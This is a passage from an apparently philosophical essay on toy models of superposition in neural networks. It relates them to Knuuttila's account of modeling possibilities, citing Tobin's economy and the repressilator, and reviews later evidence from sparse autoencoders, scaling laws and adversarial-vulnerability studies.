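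In narrow networks, most of the loss comes from features the layer doesn't represent, so widening the layer lowers the loss slowly. Once the layer represents every feature, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width m roughly halves it.

When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones took up more of the space and the rarest were the last to get arrows. The transition needed a wider layer than it did with equal frequencies, but the loss was lower.

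The fraction of features represented in these networks rises continuously to 1, whereas with two features it jumps sharply. The theory treats the overlaps between feature vectors as random noise and doesn't use regular polygons. It still predicts the measured losses well, though it slightly overestimates them for wide layers. It therefore seems possible to understand a large network's loss without knowing exactly how its feature vectors are arranged.

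Choosing among runs mattered much less at this size. When the researchers trained ten networks at each of several settings, the differences in loss and in the fraction of features represented were too small to see on their graphs, so they trained only one network for most settings.

### Expected and unexpected results

Researchers could have predicted some of these results without a sweep. They already knew that a linear network keeps only the most important features, and Elhage and colleagues describe the need for sparsity as expected. They also had reason to think that superposition would make networks easier to attack, because when arrows overlap, an attacker can change many unimportant inputs slightly and produce a large error in an important output. But they had to run the experiment to learn how large the effect was. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely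 followed the number of features per dimension.

Elhage and colleagues found the plateau at one half and the clusters at other fractions by running the sweep. They call the plateau surprising, and they noticed the clusters only after plotting each feature separately. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the basic results with their own code, and the OpenAI group also reproduced the clusters, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

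A calculation with fixed weights could not easily have led to these findings, because it compares only arrangements that somebody has already thought of. With two features there are few to consider, but with 400 nobody had a reason to try square antiprisms. Training produced the arrangements, and much of the theory came later. Scherlis and colleagues explained capacities of 0 and 1 that Elhage and colleagues had already observed, and the theory in *Emergent phases of superposition* starts from the two groups of features found in its trained networks.

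This fits Knuuttila's point that people can find unplanned results by manipulating a model. In her example of Volterra's equations, though, someone who changes the fishing rate can calculate the new averages directly. Changing the sparsity means training new weights, and the training algorithm can miss the best ones. Mathematical analysis revealed two arrangements that Elhage and colleagues' sweeps had not. McGrath found the averaging solution by solving the loss exactly, and Chen and colleagues showed that a hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagons their training runs reached.

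## What the sweeps establish about possible networks

None of the networks in these sweeps does a useful job, so the results matter mainly if people can learn about other networks from them. Knuuttila (2021) argues that people often use models to learn what is *possible*, whether or not anything in the world is that way.

She distinguishes two kinds of possibility. A claim is epistemically possible if nothing scientists know rules it out. A state of affairs is objectively possible if the world could be that way, whether or not it is and whatever anyone knows. Suppose a tossed coin lies under a cup. For all the onlookers know, it shows heads, so heads is epistemically possible. If someone lifts the cup and finds tails, heads is no longer epistemically possible, but the coin still could have landed heads. Something can also be epistemically possible but objectively impossible. Before Carnot,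 for all engineers knew, an engine using some other vapor might have beaten the limit he later found, though in fact no engine could.

The difference affects how one should judge a model. Scientists may have several epistemically possible models of one actual system, such as the clock in a cell, and expect evidence to eliminate all but one. *Who is a Modeler?* (Weisberg 2004) cites the biologist R. A. Fisher, who thought that the only way to understand why sexual reproduction always involves two sexes was to model a species with three. The absence of such a species does not count against the model, because a model of an objective possibility does not have to match an actual system.

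In *Modeling the Possible*, Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues give several reasons why philosophers long neglected such models. Those who studied representation mostly assumed that the target was an actual system. Those who studied explanation treated a model of how something could happen as a draft of a model of how it does happen. Others distrusted talk of possibility. John Norton, for example, thinks scientists are justified in calling an event possible only if their evidence allows it. This is fair, because anyone can write down equations for something that could not exist. Knuuttila's two main examples meet this demand to different degrees.

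### Tobin's imaginary economy

In the 1960s, Milton Friedman and other monetarist economists argued that changes in the amount of money drive national income and prices. Friedman wrote that inflation is "always and everywhere a monetary phenomenon". Much of their evidence was about timing. Over the business cycle, both the money stock and its rate of change turned before income did.

Critics objected that coming first is not the same as causing. The economist James Tobin (1969), in *Money and Income*, instead accepted the timing evidence and asked whether an economy in which money causes nothing could produce it.

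Tobin built two model economies. In his "Friedman" economy, the monetary authorities set the money supply, and income responds. In his "ultra-Keynesian" economy, investment and government spending determine income, and the money supply adapts to the needs of trade. He fixed the price level and made investment insensitive to interest rates. He then worked out when money and income would reach their turning points in each.

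A simpler example than Tobin's shows how a passive quantity can peak before the quantity it responds to. Suppose income and sales rise and fall together smoothly over a four-year cycle. Firms borrow more when sales are high and when sales are growing, and banks supply whatever the firms ask for. Sales grow fastest a year before they peak, so if the two motives for borrowing have equal weight, the stock of money peaks halfway between those two dates, six months before income. Money grows fastest a year before its own peak. Someone who saw only the dates might conclude that money was driving income.

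Tobin told a conference in 1969 that the whole timing pattern in his ultra-Keynesian economy, not just money's lead, precisely matched the evidence that Friedman and Anna Schwartz had summarized, while the implications of their own theory differed considerably from it. Friedman responded that he knew better than to treat timing as evidence about causes. Tobin said that, in that case, all those pages about timing were irrelevant detail. Friedman also complained that one of the equations was not genuinely Keynesian, but Tobin's argument only required an economy in which money turned first despite having no causal role.

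Tobin wrote that he did not believe in the ultra-Keynesian model. Knuuttila concludes that Tobin still learned something from the model, even though it did not represent any actual economy, because it established an economic possibility.

It is less clear how strong a possibility Tobin's model established. A consistent set of equations is enough to show that the timing evidence does not logically imply that money causes income. But if no economy like Tobin's could exist, the timing would still be good evidence for Friedman's view. Knuuttila notes that Tobin does not say in his paper whether one could. She points instead to economists, from Knut Wicksell to today's post-Keynesians, who have developed theories in which the money supply responds to the economy.

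Tobin's conference remarks give another reason to take the possibility seriously. The monetarists themselves complained that the Federal Reserve had supplied money on demand for years, letting the supply rise in expansions and fall in slumps. If so, money was at least partly passive in the period they studied, and Tobin's economy is closer to the real one than his disclaimer suggests, though money could still have affected income.

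### A clock made of genes

Biologists can sometimes go further and build the system whose possibility is in doubt. Even single-celled organisms have daily rhythms. From the early 1960s, researchers used the engineering idea of feedback to explain these rhythms, proposing loops in which the products of some genes control other genes. Nobody had shown directly that such a loop would work in a cell until Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built one, the repressilator, in 2000.

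The repressilator is a ring of three genes, each of which produces a protein that blocks the next gene. When protein A is plentiful, it blocks gene B, so protein B runs low. With little protein B to block gene C, protein C builds up and blocks gene A. As protein A runs low, protein B builds up again and blocks gene C, which frees gene A.

A ring of two genes could settle with one on and the other off. A ring of three cannot settle into such an on-off pattern, because each gene would have to be in the opposite state from the one before it, which is impossible with an odd number of genes. All three could still settle at an intermediate level of activity, so whether the ring oscillates depends on the quantities involved.

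Elowitz and Leibler first explored these quantities with a mathematical model that tracked the three proteins and their messenger RNAs, the molecules that carry each gene's instructions. Their simulations showed that sustained cycles were more likely if each gene was very active when free and nearly silent when blocked. Equations are easy to change, so they are useful for finding promising settings. But the equations could not show that the loop would work in a living cell, where most of the relevant quantities were unknown.

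The researchers then put the genes into *E. coli* bacteria, along with a fluorescent protein that made the cycles visible under a microscope. No natural organism has these three genes in this arrangement. According to *Biological Oscillators in Nanonetworks*, the cycles lasted 150 minutes on average in the simulation and 160 minutes, give or take 40, in the bacteria. At least 40 percent of the cells oscillated. Elowitz later called the appearance of the cycles "both reassuring and somewhat surprising".

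The bacteria showed that the loop could work in a cell, but the timing and strength of its cycles varied from cell to cell. The cause was hard to find in the bacteria because researchers cannot easily adjust a living circuit or see what is happening in it, so they returned to the computer and added random fluctuations to the equations. The results indicated that chance events inside the cells caused the variation, which raised the question of how any cell keeps regular time.

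To study that question, other researchers built electronic versions in which three voltages represent the three protein levels. Buldú and colleagues built one that kept a regular rhythm despite electrical noise, and a group of these circuits could synchronize. But the researchers could not use the circuits to explain why the bacteria failed to synchronize, because they did not know how to match the electrical quantities to the biochemical ones.

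Later circuits are closer to the biology. *An Electronic Analog of Synthetic Genetic Networks* (Hellen, Volkov and colleagues, 2011) describes a circuit that follows the production and breakdown of proteins more accurately and has easily adjustable settings. *Electronic Implementation of a Repressilator with Quorum Sensing Feedback* (Hellen, Dana and colleagues, 2013) adds feedback based on quorum sensing, the chemical signaling by which bacteria detect one another. Both circuits behaved much as numerical calculations predicted, which is good evidence that they follow the equations but doesn't show whether bacteria follow them too.

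Biologists have also run the repressilator outside cells, in a mixture of cell components. *Regulatory Components for Bacterial Cell-Free Systems Engineering* reports that they built the original three-gene ring this way, and later a five-gene ring. They had to keep feeding and diluting the mixtures to maintain the oscillations. The loop evidently does not need a living cell, although a cell-free experiment could not show that it works in one.

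Knuuttila considers the repressilator only a partial success because its cycles are so noisy. Even so, the bacteria provide a kind of evidence Tobin never had, since he could show that his economy followed from his equations but could not build it.

### Whether a possibility needs a target

Knuuttila argues that neither the ultra-Keynesian economy nor the repressilator represents an actual system, and that calling them representations of nonexistent systems would explain nothing. Sartori replies that both can represent actual systems if the key translates facts about the model into claims about what a target *could* do. Tobin's result then becomes the claim that, under certain conditions, money in a real economy could lead income without causing it.

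Sartori compares this with James Nguyen's account of toy models, which treats a result as a claim about what the target is susceptible to. On this view, Schelling's checkerboard supports the claim that a real town is susceptible to segregation even if its residents have only mild preferences. Sartori adds that Tobin's model could hardly compete with Friedman's unless both were about the same economies, though he accepts that Tobin was not trying to describe how those economies work.

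This reply removes the need for nonexistent targets, and it is clearer than Knuuttila's account about what Tobin's result concerns. But adding "could" to a result is easy. The same kind of key would turn a drawing of a perpetual-motion machine into the claim that a real machine could run forever. Sartori can answer that the claim is false and that the evidence against it comes from outside the drawing, as he says of claims about targets in general. Sartori thus identifies what modelers are claiming, but Knuuttila's attention to different media better explains how they get evidence for it.

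Sjölin Wirling, in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, connects the two by describing modeling as creating and studying a counterpart that resembles the target in relevant ways. What actually happens in the counterpart is then evidence of what could happen in the target. Someone who has seen one teacup shatter knows that a similar one could. This account fits the repressilator, since one *E. coli* cell is much like another, but it fits Tobin's work less well because he had only equations to observe. It also relies on similarity, which DEKI does not, and modelers still have to work out which similarities are relevant.

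### Existence, dependence and surprise

The most secure result of the superposition experiments is that a trained network can represent more features than it has dimensions. One network that does so is enough to show that it is possible. Elhage and colleagues stress that superposition actually occurs in their networks and is not just a useful way of describing them.

Writing the pentagon's weights into a network by hand would have shown that such a network can exist, but not that training can produce one, and language models get their weights from training. For example, the hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, but none of Chen and colleagues' pentagons turned into hexagons during training.

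The sweeps also show how superposition depends on the feature probability p, the importance I and the hidden dimension m across a range of possible networks. Knuuttila draws here on the philosopher Soazig Le Bihan, who describes understanding in terms of possibilities. In Le Bihan's account, people who want to understand a phenomenon need to know how a particular set of dependencies can produce it, how different sets of dependencies are related, and which constraints hold across all of them.

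Researchers who study superposition in small networks know why rare features come to share dimensions. They also know that sharing never helps without the output ReLU, and that the features' total capacity cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

Establishing these constraints took algebra, because sweeps alone could not rule out exceptions. Even if 10,000 linear networks failed to use superposition, the next might still succeed.

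Other dependence results hold only for particular designs. The threshold of p = 4/7, for instance, would change if the feature values were distributed differently or the loss were not the squared error. Researchers can test how far a result extends by changing the design and checking whether the result still holds.

Ecologists have done this with Volterra's equations, which imply that killing predators and prey alike raises the proportion of prey. Weisberg describes how Joan Roughgarden found the same effect in models that limit the growth of the prey and in models whose predators can eat only so much. The effect therefore applies to many more possible ecosystems than the lasting cycles, which depend on unlimited growth.

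Superposition researchers have done something similar, though not as a single planned study. Sparser features led to more sharing in networks with and without hidden ReLUs, in the absolute-value task, and in Scherlis and colleagues' network, which computes with squared features. The plateau near half a dimension per feature did not appear in that last network, so the general effect of sparsity has better support than the plateau or any exact threshold. There are still few tests, though, and in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiment, changing only the exponent of the loss changed whether the network shared its neurons among all the features.

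By contrast, nobody was looking for the polygons and polyhedra, so they fit awkwardly with Knuuttila's description of models as devices for answering questions. Her own example, the repressilator, also produced something unexpected. Elowitz and Leibler built it to find out whether a loop could oscillate, and its noise became a new problem that others studied with new models. Similarly, the clusters of feature dimensionalities led Elhage and colleagues to the Thomson problem. Knuuttila's description can accommodate both cases if it includes questions that arise from working with the model.

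Elhage and colleagues were also surprised to see some features jump from one dimensionality to another during training, with the loss dropping at the same time. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks are made up of many small jumps like these. Nothing they knew ruled this out, so it was epistemically possible, but their small networks could not confirm it. They expect superposition to carry over to real networks but are much less sure about the geometry and the jumps, a ranking they describe as intuition.

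### Both an instance and a proxy

The network with five features is itself a trained neural network, so it realizes the possibility in question. The repressilator also realizes the possibility it is used to show, but Tobin's equations do not. The inference from "this trained network uses superposition" to "a trained network can use superposition" needs no key.

However, trained networks are a very broad class. Elhage and colleagues have shown that training can produce superposition in a small network, but it takes a further step to conclude that it can do so in a transformer that predicts text. Elowitz and Leibler's genes had to work inside a living cell, among all its other reactions, whereas the small network runs on its own. In this respect it is more like the cell-free version of the repressilator, which uses the same kinds of parts outside the system they normally belong to. The counterpart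 of the experiment in bacteria would be to demonstrate superposition inside a working language model.

The researchers do want to take that step, and they call their toy models "useful proxies" for studying the superposition they suspect exists in real networks. Tobin had no such suspicion about real economies. The small network differs from both of Knuuttila's examples because it is both an instance of what it demonstrates and a stand-in for something else. Sartori's account easily covers its role as a stand-in. The language model is the target, and the key yields the claim that the language model could store features in superposition.

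The word "could" is ambiguous here. Whether training can produce superposition in a language model is a question of objective possibility. But a particular trained model either uses superposition or doesn't, and researchers who say that it *may* mean that they don't know, as with the coin under the cup. The small networks make superposition a more credible hypothesis by removing one reason for dismissing it, but they can't show whether a particular model uses it.

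### Matching a pattern and matching its cause

A proxy for an actual system must meet a stricter standard than a model of a mere possibility. Knuuttila holds that her two examples are typically meant to have only dynamical fidelity, a match with the phenomenon. In her view, a model of an actual target also needs representational fidelity, a match with its causes. Weisberg treats both as criteria that modelers set for themselves. For example, an ecologist might accept a predator–prey model only if its population sizes are within 10 of the real ones.

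Tobin's paper shows that a model's dynamical fidelity, or how well it matches the observed pattern, is not enough to establish the cause, because different causes can produce the same pattern. His ultra-Keynesian economy matched the timing evidence better than his Friedman economy did, but he did not conclude from this that money has no effect.

If we apply the distinction to the sweeps, the output to match is the occurrence of polysemantic neurons. The list of numbers that the small network reconstructs does not count as the output, because nobody compares it with the text that a language model writes. Elhage and colleagues say that the best test of their toy models is whether the predictions agree with what researchers have observed about polysemantic neurons.

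Researchers cannot apply this test directly to the original small network, because nothing distinguishes the axes of its hidden units from any other directions. They can apply it to the absolute-value network, which does fairly well. Many of its neurons respond strongly to one feature and weakly to a few others. Researchers had already seen something similar in language models, where many neurons seem to have a single meaning until one looks at their weaker activations. The sweeps therefore achieve some dynamical fidelity, but only of a loose, qualitative kind. They have no error tolerance like the ecologist's, and they do not predict how many polysemantic neurons a given language model should have.

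The small networks would represent language models faithfully only if language models also had polysemantic neurons because they have more sparse features than dimensions. But a harmless rotation can produce such neurons too. The small networks show that crowding could be the cause, much as Tobin's economy showed that spending could be, but in both cases a rival explanation fits the same pattern.

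Researchers have much better evidence about causes in the small networks, because a sweep is a controlled experiment on them. Researchers can make features sparser, hold everything else fixed, and watch neurons that responded to one feature begin to respond to several. To find out whether sparsity has the same effect in a language model, they have to examine the language model.

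## From small networks to language models

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about its geometry and how features develop during training. They thought real networks would probably also contain both neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They were more tentative about the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack, which they qualified with "perhaps".

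They also listed four observations of trained networks that agreed with the small ones:

1. Many kinds of trained network contain polysemantic neurons, as the absolute-value network does.
2. Polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single meaning often occur in the same layer, again as in the absolute-value network.
3. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Later layers detect more complex things, such as floppy ears instead of edges, and these are rarer. In the small networks, rarer features lead to more polysemantic neurons.
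4. In transformer language models, the first layer of neurons is often extremely polysemantic. These neurons may have to separate the meanings of a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. "Die", for example, is a verb in English and an article in German. Each such meaning would be rare.

The first two observations are weak support, because Elhage and colleagues built the small networks to explain polysemantic neurons. The other two concern a more specific prediction, about the effect of sparsity. But the true features of a real network are unknown, so nobody had measured how rare they were in either network. The trends also differ, with polysemantic neurons concentrated in the vision network's late layers and in the language models' first layer. Elhage and colleagues explain both trends by supposing that features are rare wherever neurons are polysemantic. Without a separate measure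 of rarity, they could have explained the reverse of each trend in the same way.

Even the meaning of a single neuron is hard to establish. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others of the inputs that most strongly activate a given neuron. These inputs often share an obvious theme, but the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction share one about as often.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues came closer to a direct test in 2023 with the Pythia family of language models. As Shi and colleagues describe it, they found neurons in early layers that distinguish a compound term from other word pairs sharing one of its words, but also respond to unrelated phrases. For one compound, adding the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other pairs they observed. This would be expected if the layer spreads each feature over several neurons and each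 neuron serves several features. However, Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons, which superposition requires.

Researchers found neurons with a clearer role in middle layers, including one that responds to French text. Switching off such a neuron raised the loss by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can evidently detect French without contributing much to the model's predictions of French text.

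### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features in superposition, researchers can try to recover the features' directions after training. Elhage and colleagues described this in 2022 as a massive engineering problem, and noted that nobody would know how many directions to look for. The most common method since then has been the sparse autoencoder, a two-layer network trained on another network's activations.

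The small networks in earlier sections squeeze many numbers into a few and then expand them again. A sparse autoencoder does the reverse. Its first layer turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers, f₁ to f_F, using a matrix, a bias and a ReLU. Its second layer gives each number an arrow dᵢ and adds up the scaled arrows to reconstruct the activations:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

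If every arrow has length 1, the loss for one input is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active unit, so training favors reconstructions that use only a few units. Researchers often call these units features. Shi and colleagues call them latents, which is clearer because it is an open question whether they match the features the original network uses.

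Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic released that year. They trained three autoencoders of different sizes on activations from the middle of the model. Many latents were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Share dead | Latents still in use |
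|---|---|---|
| about 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| about 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| about 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. One latent was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to brain science, sarcasm or errors in code. When the researchers raised or lowered a latent's activation, Claude's output changed in ways that fit their interpretation of that latent.

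These experiments are good evidence that features are directions, an assumption Elhage and colleagues built into the small networks. If pushing activations along a direction makes a model write about a bridge, that direction has something to do with how the model represents the bridge. The experiments are weaker evidence for superposition, because Templeton and colleagues start from that hypothesis and present the autoencoder as the natural method "if one believes these hypotheses".

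The number of latents cannot show whether the original layer has superposition either. Although Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, 12 million latents is far more than the few thousand dimensions typical of language models at the time. But researchers choose how many latents an autoencoder has, and it may use the extra ones even when the layer has no superposition.

For example, suppose a layer has two units and only two features, "red" and "square", in orthogonal directions. An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct every input exactly. A red square activates both latents, so the sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 (times λ). An autoencoder with a third latent, pointing halfway between the other two, can represent a red square with that latent alone. The diagonal has length √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41 (times λ). Training therefore favors three latents with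 overlapping directions, and a researcher who counted them would find three features when the layer has only two.

Shi and colleagues describe similar effects in trained autoencoders. A latent for a specific case can activate in place of a more general one, leaving the general latent inactive where it should be active. In one comparison by Dan Braun and others, a standard autoencoder had 593 latents near a single direction. Another autoencoder, trained to preserve the language model's output as well as its later activations, had two. Disrupting that direction on every token except the first hardly changed the language model's output.

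Readable latents and high scores on several standard evaluations also do not establish that an autoencoder has learned the network's own directions. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. According to Shi and colleagues, these scored close to normal autoencoders on those evaluations.

Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts get latents of their own only in larger autoencoders. Similarly, the rarest features in the small networks are the last to get arrows. But here the shortage of space is in the autoencoder, so Claude may represent a rare concept well even if an autoencoder with a million latents has none for it.

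Researchers can do better on a narrow task where they already know some of the features. Makelov and colleagues used a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, works out which of two people in a sentence received something. Earlier research had identified the properties that matter, such as each name and its position. For each property, the team averaged the model's activations over inputs that had it and subtracted the overall average to get a reference set of directions. Autoencoders trained on text from this task came close to the reference on three tests of whether the directions control the model's answers. Autoencoders trained on general text did worse on all three, though the team had spent less effort tuning them.

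This comparison provides part of the missing list of features, but only for properties that somebody has already identified. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features for Claude 3 Sonnet is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to check whether it captures the model's computations.

### Predicting loss from width

A different approach is to derive a number from a small network and look for it in language models. Language models' loss falls roughly as a power law as the models get larger, but researchers disagree about why. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that superposition is an important part of the reason.

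They used nearly the same small network as Elhage and colleagues, but made some features more frequent than others. In one set of experiments, the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means a steeper drop from common features to rare ones. To control how much superposition occurred, at each training step they either shrank all the weights, which discouraged it, or pushed every feature's arrow toward length 1, which encouraged it.

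With little superposition, a network with m hidden units represents roughly the m most common features and leaves out the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it leaves out. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, that total shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling m lowers the loss by only 13 percent.

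With strong superposition, every feature has an arrow and most of the loss comes from interference. That loss depends on the squared dot products of the arrows. In a model of width m, a unit arrow has m components along perpendicular axes. The squares of these components add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The squared dot product of two unit arrows in unrelated directions therefore also averages 1/m, so doubling the width should halve the loss.

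The trained networks followed this rule. With 10,240 features and three patterns of frequency, the loss fell as 1/m raised to the powers 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. When frequencies dropped very steeply, with α above 1.5, the rule failed and the exponent rose to roughly 2(α − 1).

Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of open-weight language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

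L = C/m^a + K

Here m is the model's width. C and the exponent a are the same for all models, while K takes a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. K is needed because no model, however wide, can predict text perfectly. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. With this exponent, doubling the width cuts the part of the loss that depends on width to about 53 percent of its previous value, instead of the predicted 50 percent. The researchers also derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on another family of models, Chinchilla.

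The most precise agreement between a small superposition network and language models is that loss is proportional to 1/m once a layer represents every feature. To make the comparison, Liu and colleagues had to drop the assumption that all features are equally frequent and decide what to count as a feature. They chose tokens, whose frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, within the range where the small networks obey the 1/m rule.

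With this choice, Liu and colleagues could look for superposition in the language-model head, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for each token. It has one row per token, and a model may have more than 50,000 tokens but only a few thousand dimensions. All the rows had lengths well above zero, so the researchers concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The rows' average squared overlaps also fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy to fit a line.

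These measurements provide little information about the features inside a model. Any 50,000 nonzero rows in a few thousand dimensions must overlap, and rows pointing in random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m. In their September 2026 review, Shi and colleagues accept the measurements as support for one interpretation of the head, but point out that Liu and colleagues did not measure the intermediate layers, so the fit does not show what causes the loss to fall throughout the network.

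Other causes could give a similar exponent. Wider language models usually also have more layers, so the fit cannot separate the benefits of width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the losses from limited width and limited depth fall at similar rates because designers keep the two roughly in balance. They also cite another toy model, whose loss falls as 1/m because many units do the same job and their errors average out. They think this applies mainly to networks with spare capacity.

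A stronger test would change the interference in a language model and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a step toward separating the effects of width and depth in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*. They trained language models in 152 combinations of size and shape, with 300,000 to 50 million parameters, to compare wide, shallow models with narrow, deep ones of the same size.

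The small network's table of overlaps, WᵀW, does not directly describe a model with many layers, so the researchers replaced it with a number, F, that measures how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its inputs and how much the responses to different inputs overlap. Among models of the same size with at least 10 million parameters, those with lower loss also had lower F, with correlations of at least 0.95. The correlation disappeared at 1 million and 1.6 million parameters (−0.19 and −0.06).

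This fits the idea that good shapes reduce interference, but F is not a count of features. Sun and colleagues also prove that prediction error and F can rise together in ordinary linear regression, which has no narrow layer and so no superposition. Both rise in that case because the regression has fitted noise in its data.

### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues mostly made their features independent, and they listed the effect of correlated features among their open questions. In real text, many features occur together. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose arrows can point in similar directions.

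Interference between correlated features can be useful, though in the original small networks it was almost always harmful. Suppose the arrows for "Christmas" and "December" have a dot product of 0.5. When both features are active with strength 1, each has a reading of 1.5, so the overlap makes both easier to detect. But in an unusual phrase such as "Christmas in July", December is inactive and still has a reading of 0.5.

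*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gave the small network records of which words appear together. When the hidden layer was narrow or training penalized large weights, the arrows formed clusters and circles instead of the regular shapes that independent features produce. Shi and colleagues note that these arrangements resemble structures others have reported in language models. Changing one assumption about the data thus made the small network more like a language model.

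The assumption about feature values also matters. Elhage and colleagues drew active values evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose a language model's layer has 4,000 units and represents a million features in random directions, with 300 of them active at strength 1. The typical interference on an inactive feature's reading is then √(300/4,000), or about 0.27. Roughly 3 percent of inactive features would have readings above one half, producing more than 30,000 false positives on every input.

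If language models have so many features, they must avoid this problem somehow. Vompa finds that the strengths of active features in language models fall off steeply, and the many weak ones cause less interference. One can also find the strongest feature first, subtract its arrow from the activations, and then look for the next. In Vompa's experiments, this method works better on language models than on vision models, whose active features are more equal in strength. A standard sparse autoencoder computes all its latents in one step, so it may miss features that a language model could recover over several layers.

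### Days of the week

Language models do not seem to represent everything as a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the months in the same way. Shi and colleagues describe a test of whether the models use these circles. Replacing the activations in the plane of the circle with activations from another input changed the models' answers to simple calendar questions accordingly.

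One can describe such a circle in two ways. If each day is a feature, as in the small networks, then seven features share two dimensions. This would be superposition, with two sevenths of a dimension per feature. Engels and colleagues instead treat the day of the week as a single feature that has seven possible values and needs two dimensions. Under that description there would be no superposition, because the feature does not share its two dimensions with any other.

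The order of the days is evidence against the simplest version of the first description. Suppose the seven features are equally common and exactly one is active at a time. Small networks can arrange features like these in regular polygons, but swapping two of the arrows would leave the loss unchanged. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders, if rotations and reflections count as the same, and the loss does not favor the orders that put Monday next to Tuesday.

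The link between neighboring days could come from the model treating the week as a cycle, which makes "two days later" a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. It could also come from neighboring days appearing in similar contexts, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that correlated one-dimensional features can form a circle when a network compresses them into a narrow layer. Shi and colleagues treat the question as unsettled. Researchers would have to give up the assumption that every feature is a single direction if the first explanation is right, but only the assumption that features are independent if the second is.

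In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues found a related case in how a language model represents a count. The values lie along a curve in a few dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder uses different latents for different stretches of the curve. Someone who counted the latents would find many features, even though the model is representing a single quantity.

Features like these limit how widely results from the small networks apply, but they do not rule out superposition. The argument by Elhage and colleagues requires only that many features be directions, and circular features could also be in superposition if a layer has too few dimensions to give each one its own plane.

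### The search for polygons

Researchers have found other geometric shapes in language models, but it is not clear that they match those in the small networks. One group reported that categories of concepts form polytopes, a class of shapes that includes polygons and polyhedra. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* notes that these differ from the regular polytopes that Elhage and colleagues found.

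*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for simplexes, a family of shapes that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron. Earlier researchers had trained transformers on artificial sequences generated by a process with a few hidden states. The transformers' activations formed a simplex with one corner for each state. If there are three states, a point in the middle of the triangle means that all three are equally likely, and a point near a corner means that one is almost certain. Researchers don't yet know whether language models do something similar for properties of ordinary text, such as a word's grammatical role.

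Even if they do, this would not confirm the geometry of the small networks. In those networks, a triangle appears because three independent features have to share two dimensions, whereas here it appears because three probabilities must add up to 1, so two numbers specify all three. So far, the evidence supports Elhage and colleagues' caution about geometry.

Their other uncertain result, about training, has had less attention outside small networks. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a network with 1,024 features and a narrow hidden layer. During the middle of training, its loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, regardless of how common or important the features were. Without the narrow layer, the exponent depended on the data and could be as low as 0.09. The researchers suggest that large language models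 may benefit in the same way, but they tested only the small network. They also fixed the overlapping arrows at random before training, so the results do not show how superposition develops.

### Interference and attacks

Elhage and colleagues' tentative suggestion about attacks has led to more direct tests of interference. Shi and colleagues review experiments by Stevinson and others on classifiers that compress their input in a narrow layer. If the classifier scores each class by taking the dot product of the activations with that class's vector, the best small change for switching the classification from b to a moves the activations in the direction of the vector for a minus the vector for b.

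On artificial data, the attacks that a standard search found pointed close to the predicted direction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the arrows became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In image classifiers based on transformers, the attacks matched the interference more closely as the researchers narrowed the layer.

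Other results are harder to reconcile. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, networks that resist attacks should have less of it. Gorton and Lewis found this in small networks, using the lengths of the arrows to estimate the number of features per dimension. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features from the latents of sparse autoencoders and found that their estimate sometimes rose as networks became more resistant. The two groups measured different things, and neither had a list of true features to check its estimate against. Shi and colleagues conclude that overlapping directions can cause vulnerability in controlled settings, but that nobody knows how often they do in deep networks generally.

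These experiments used artificial data and images, so they do not establish that interference causes errors in language models. Elhage and colleagues also predicted that "mixture of experts" models, which include many language models, should have less need for superposition. These models run only some blocks of neurons on each input, so they can have many more neurons, including specialized ones for German text or Harry Potter. Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test of this prediction but did not find one.

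## What the artifactual account leaves unexplained
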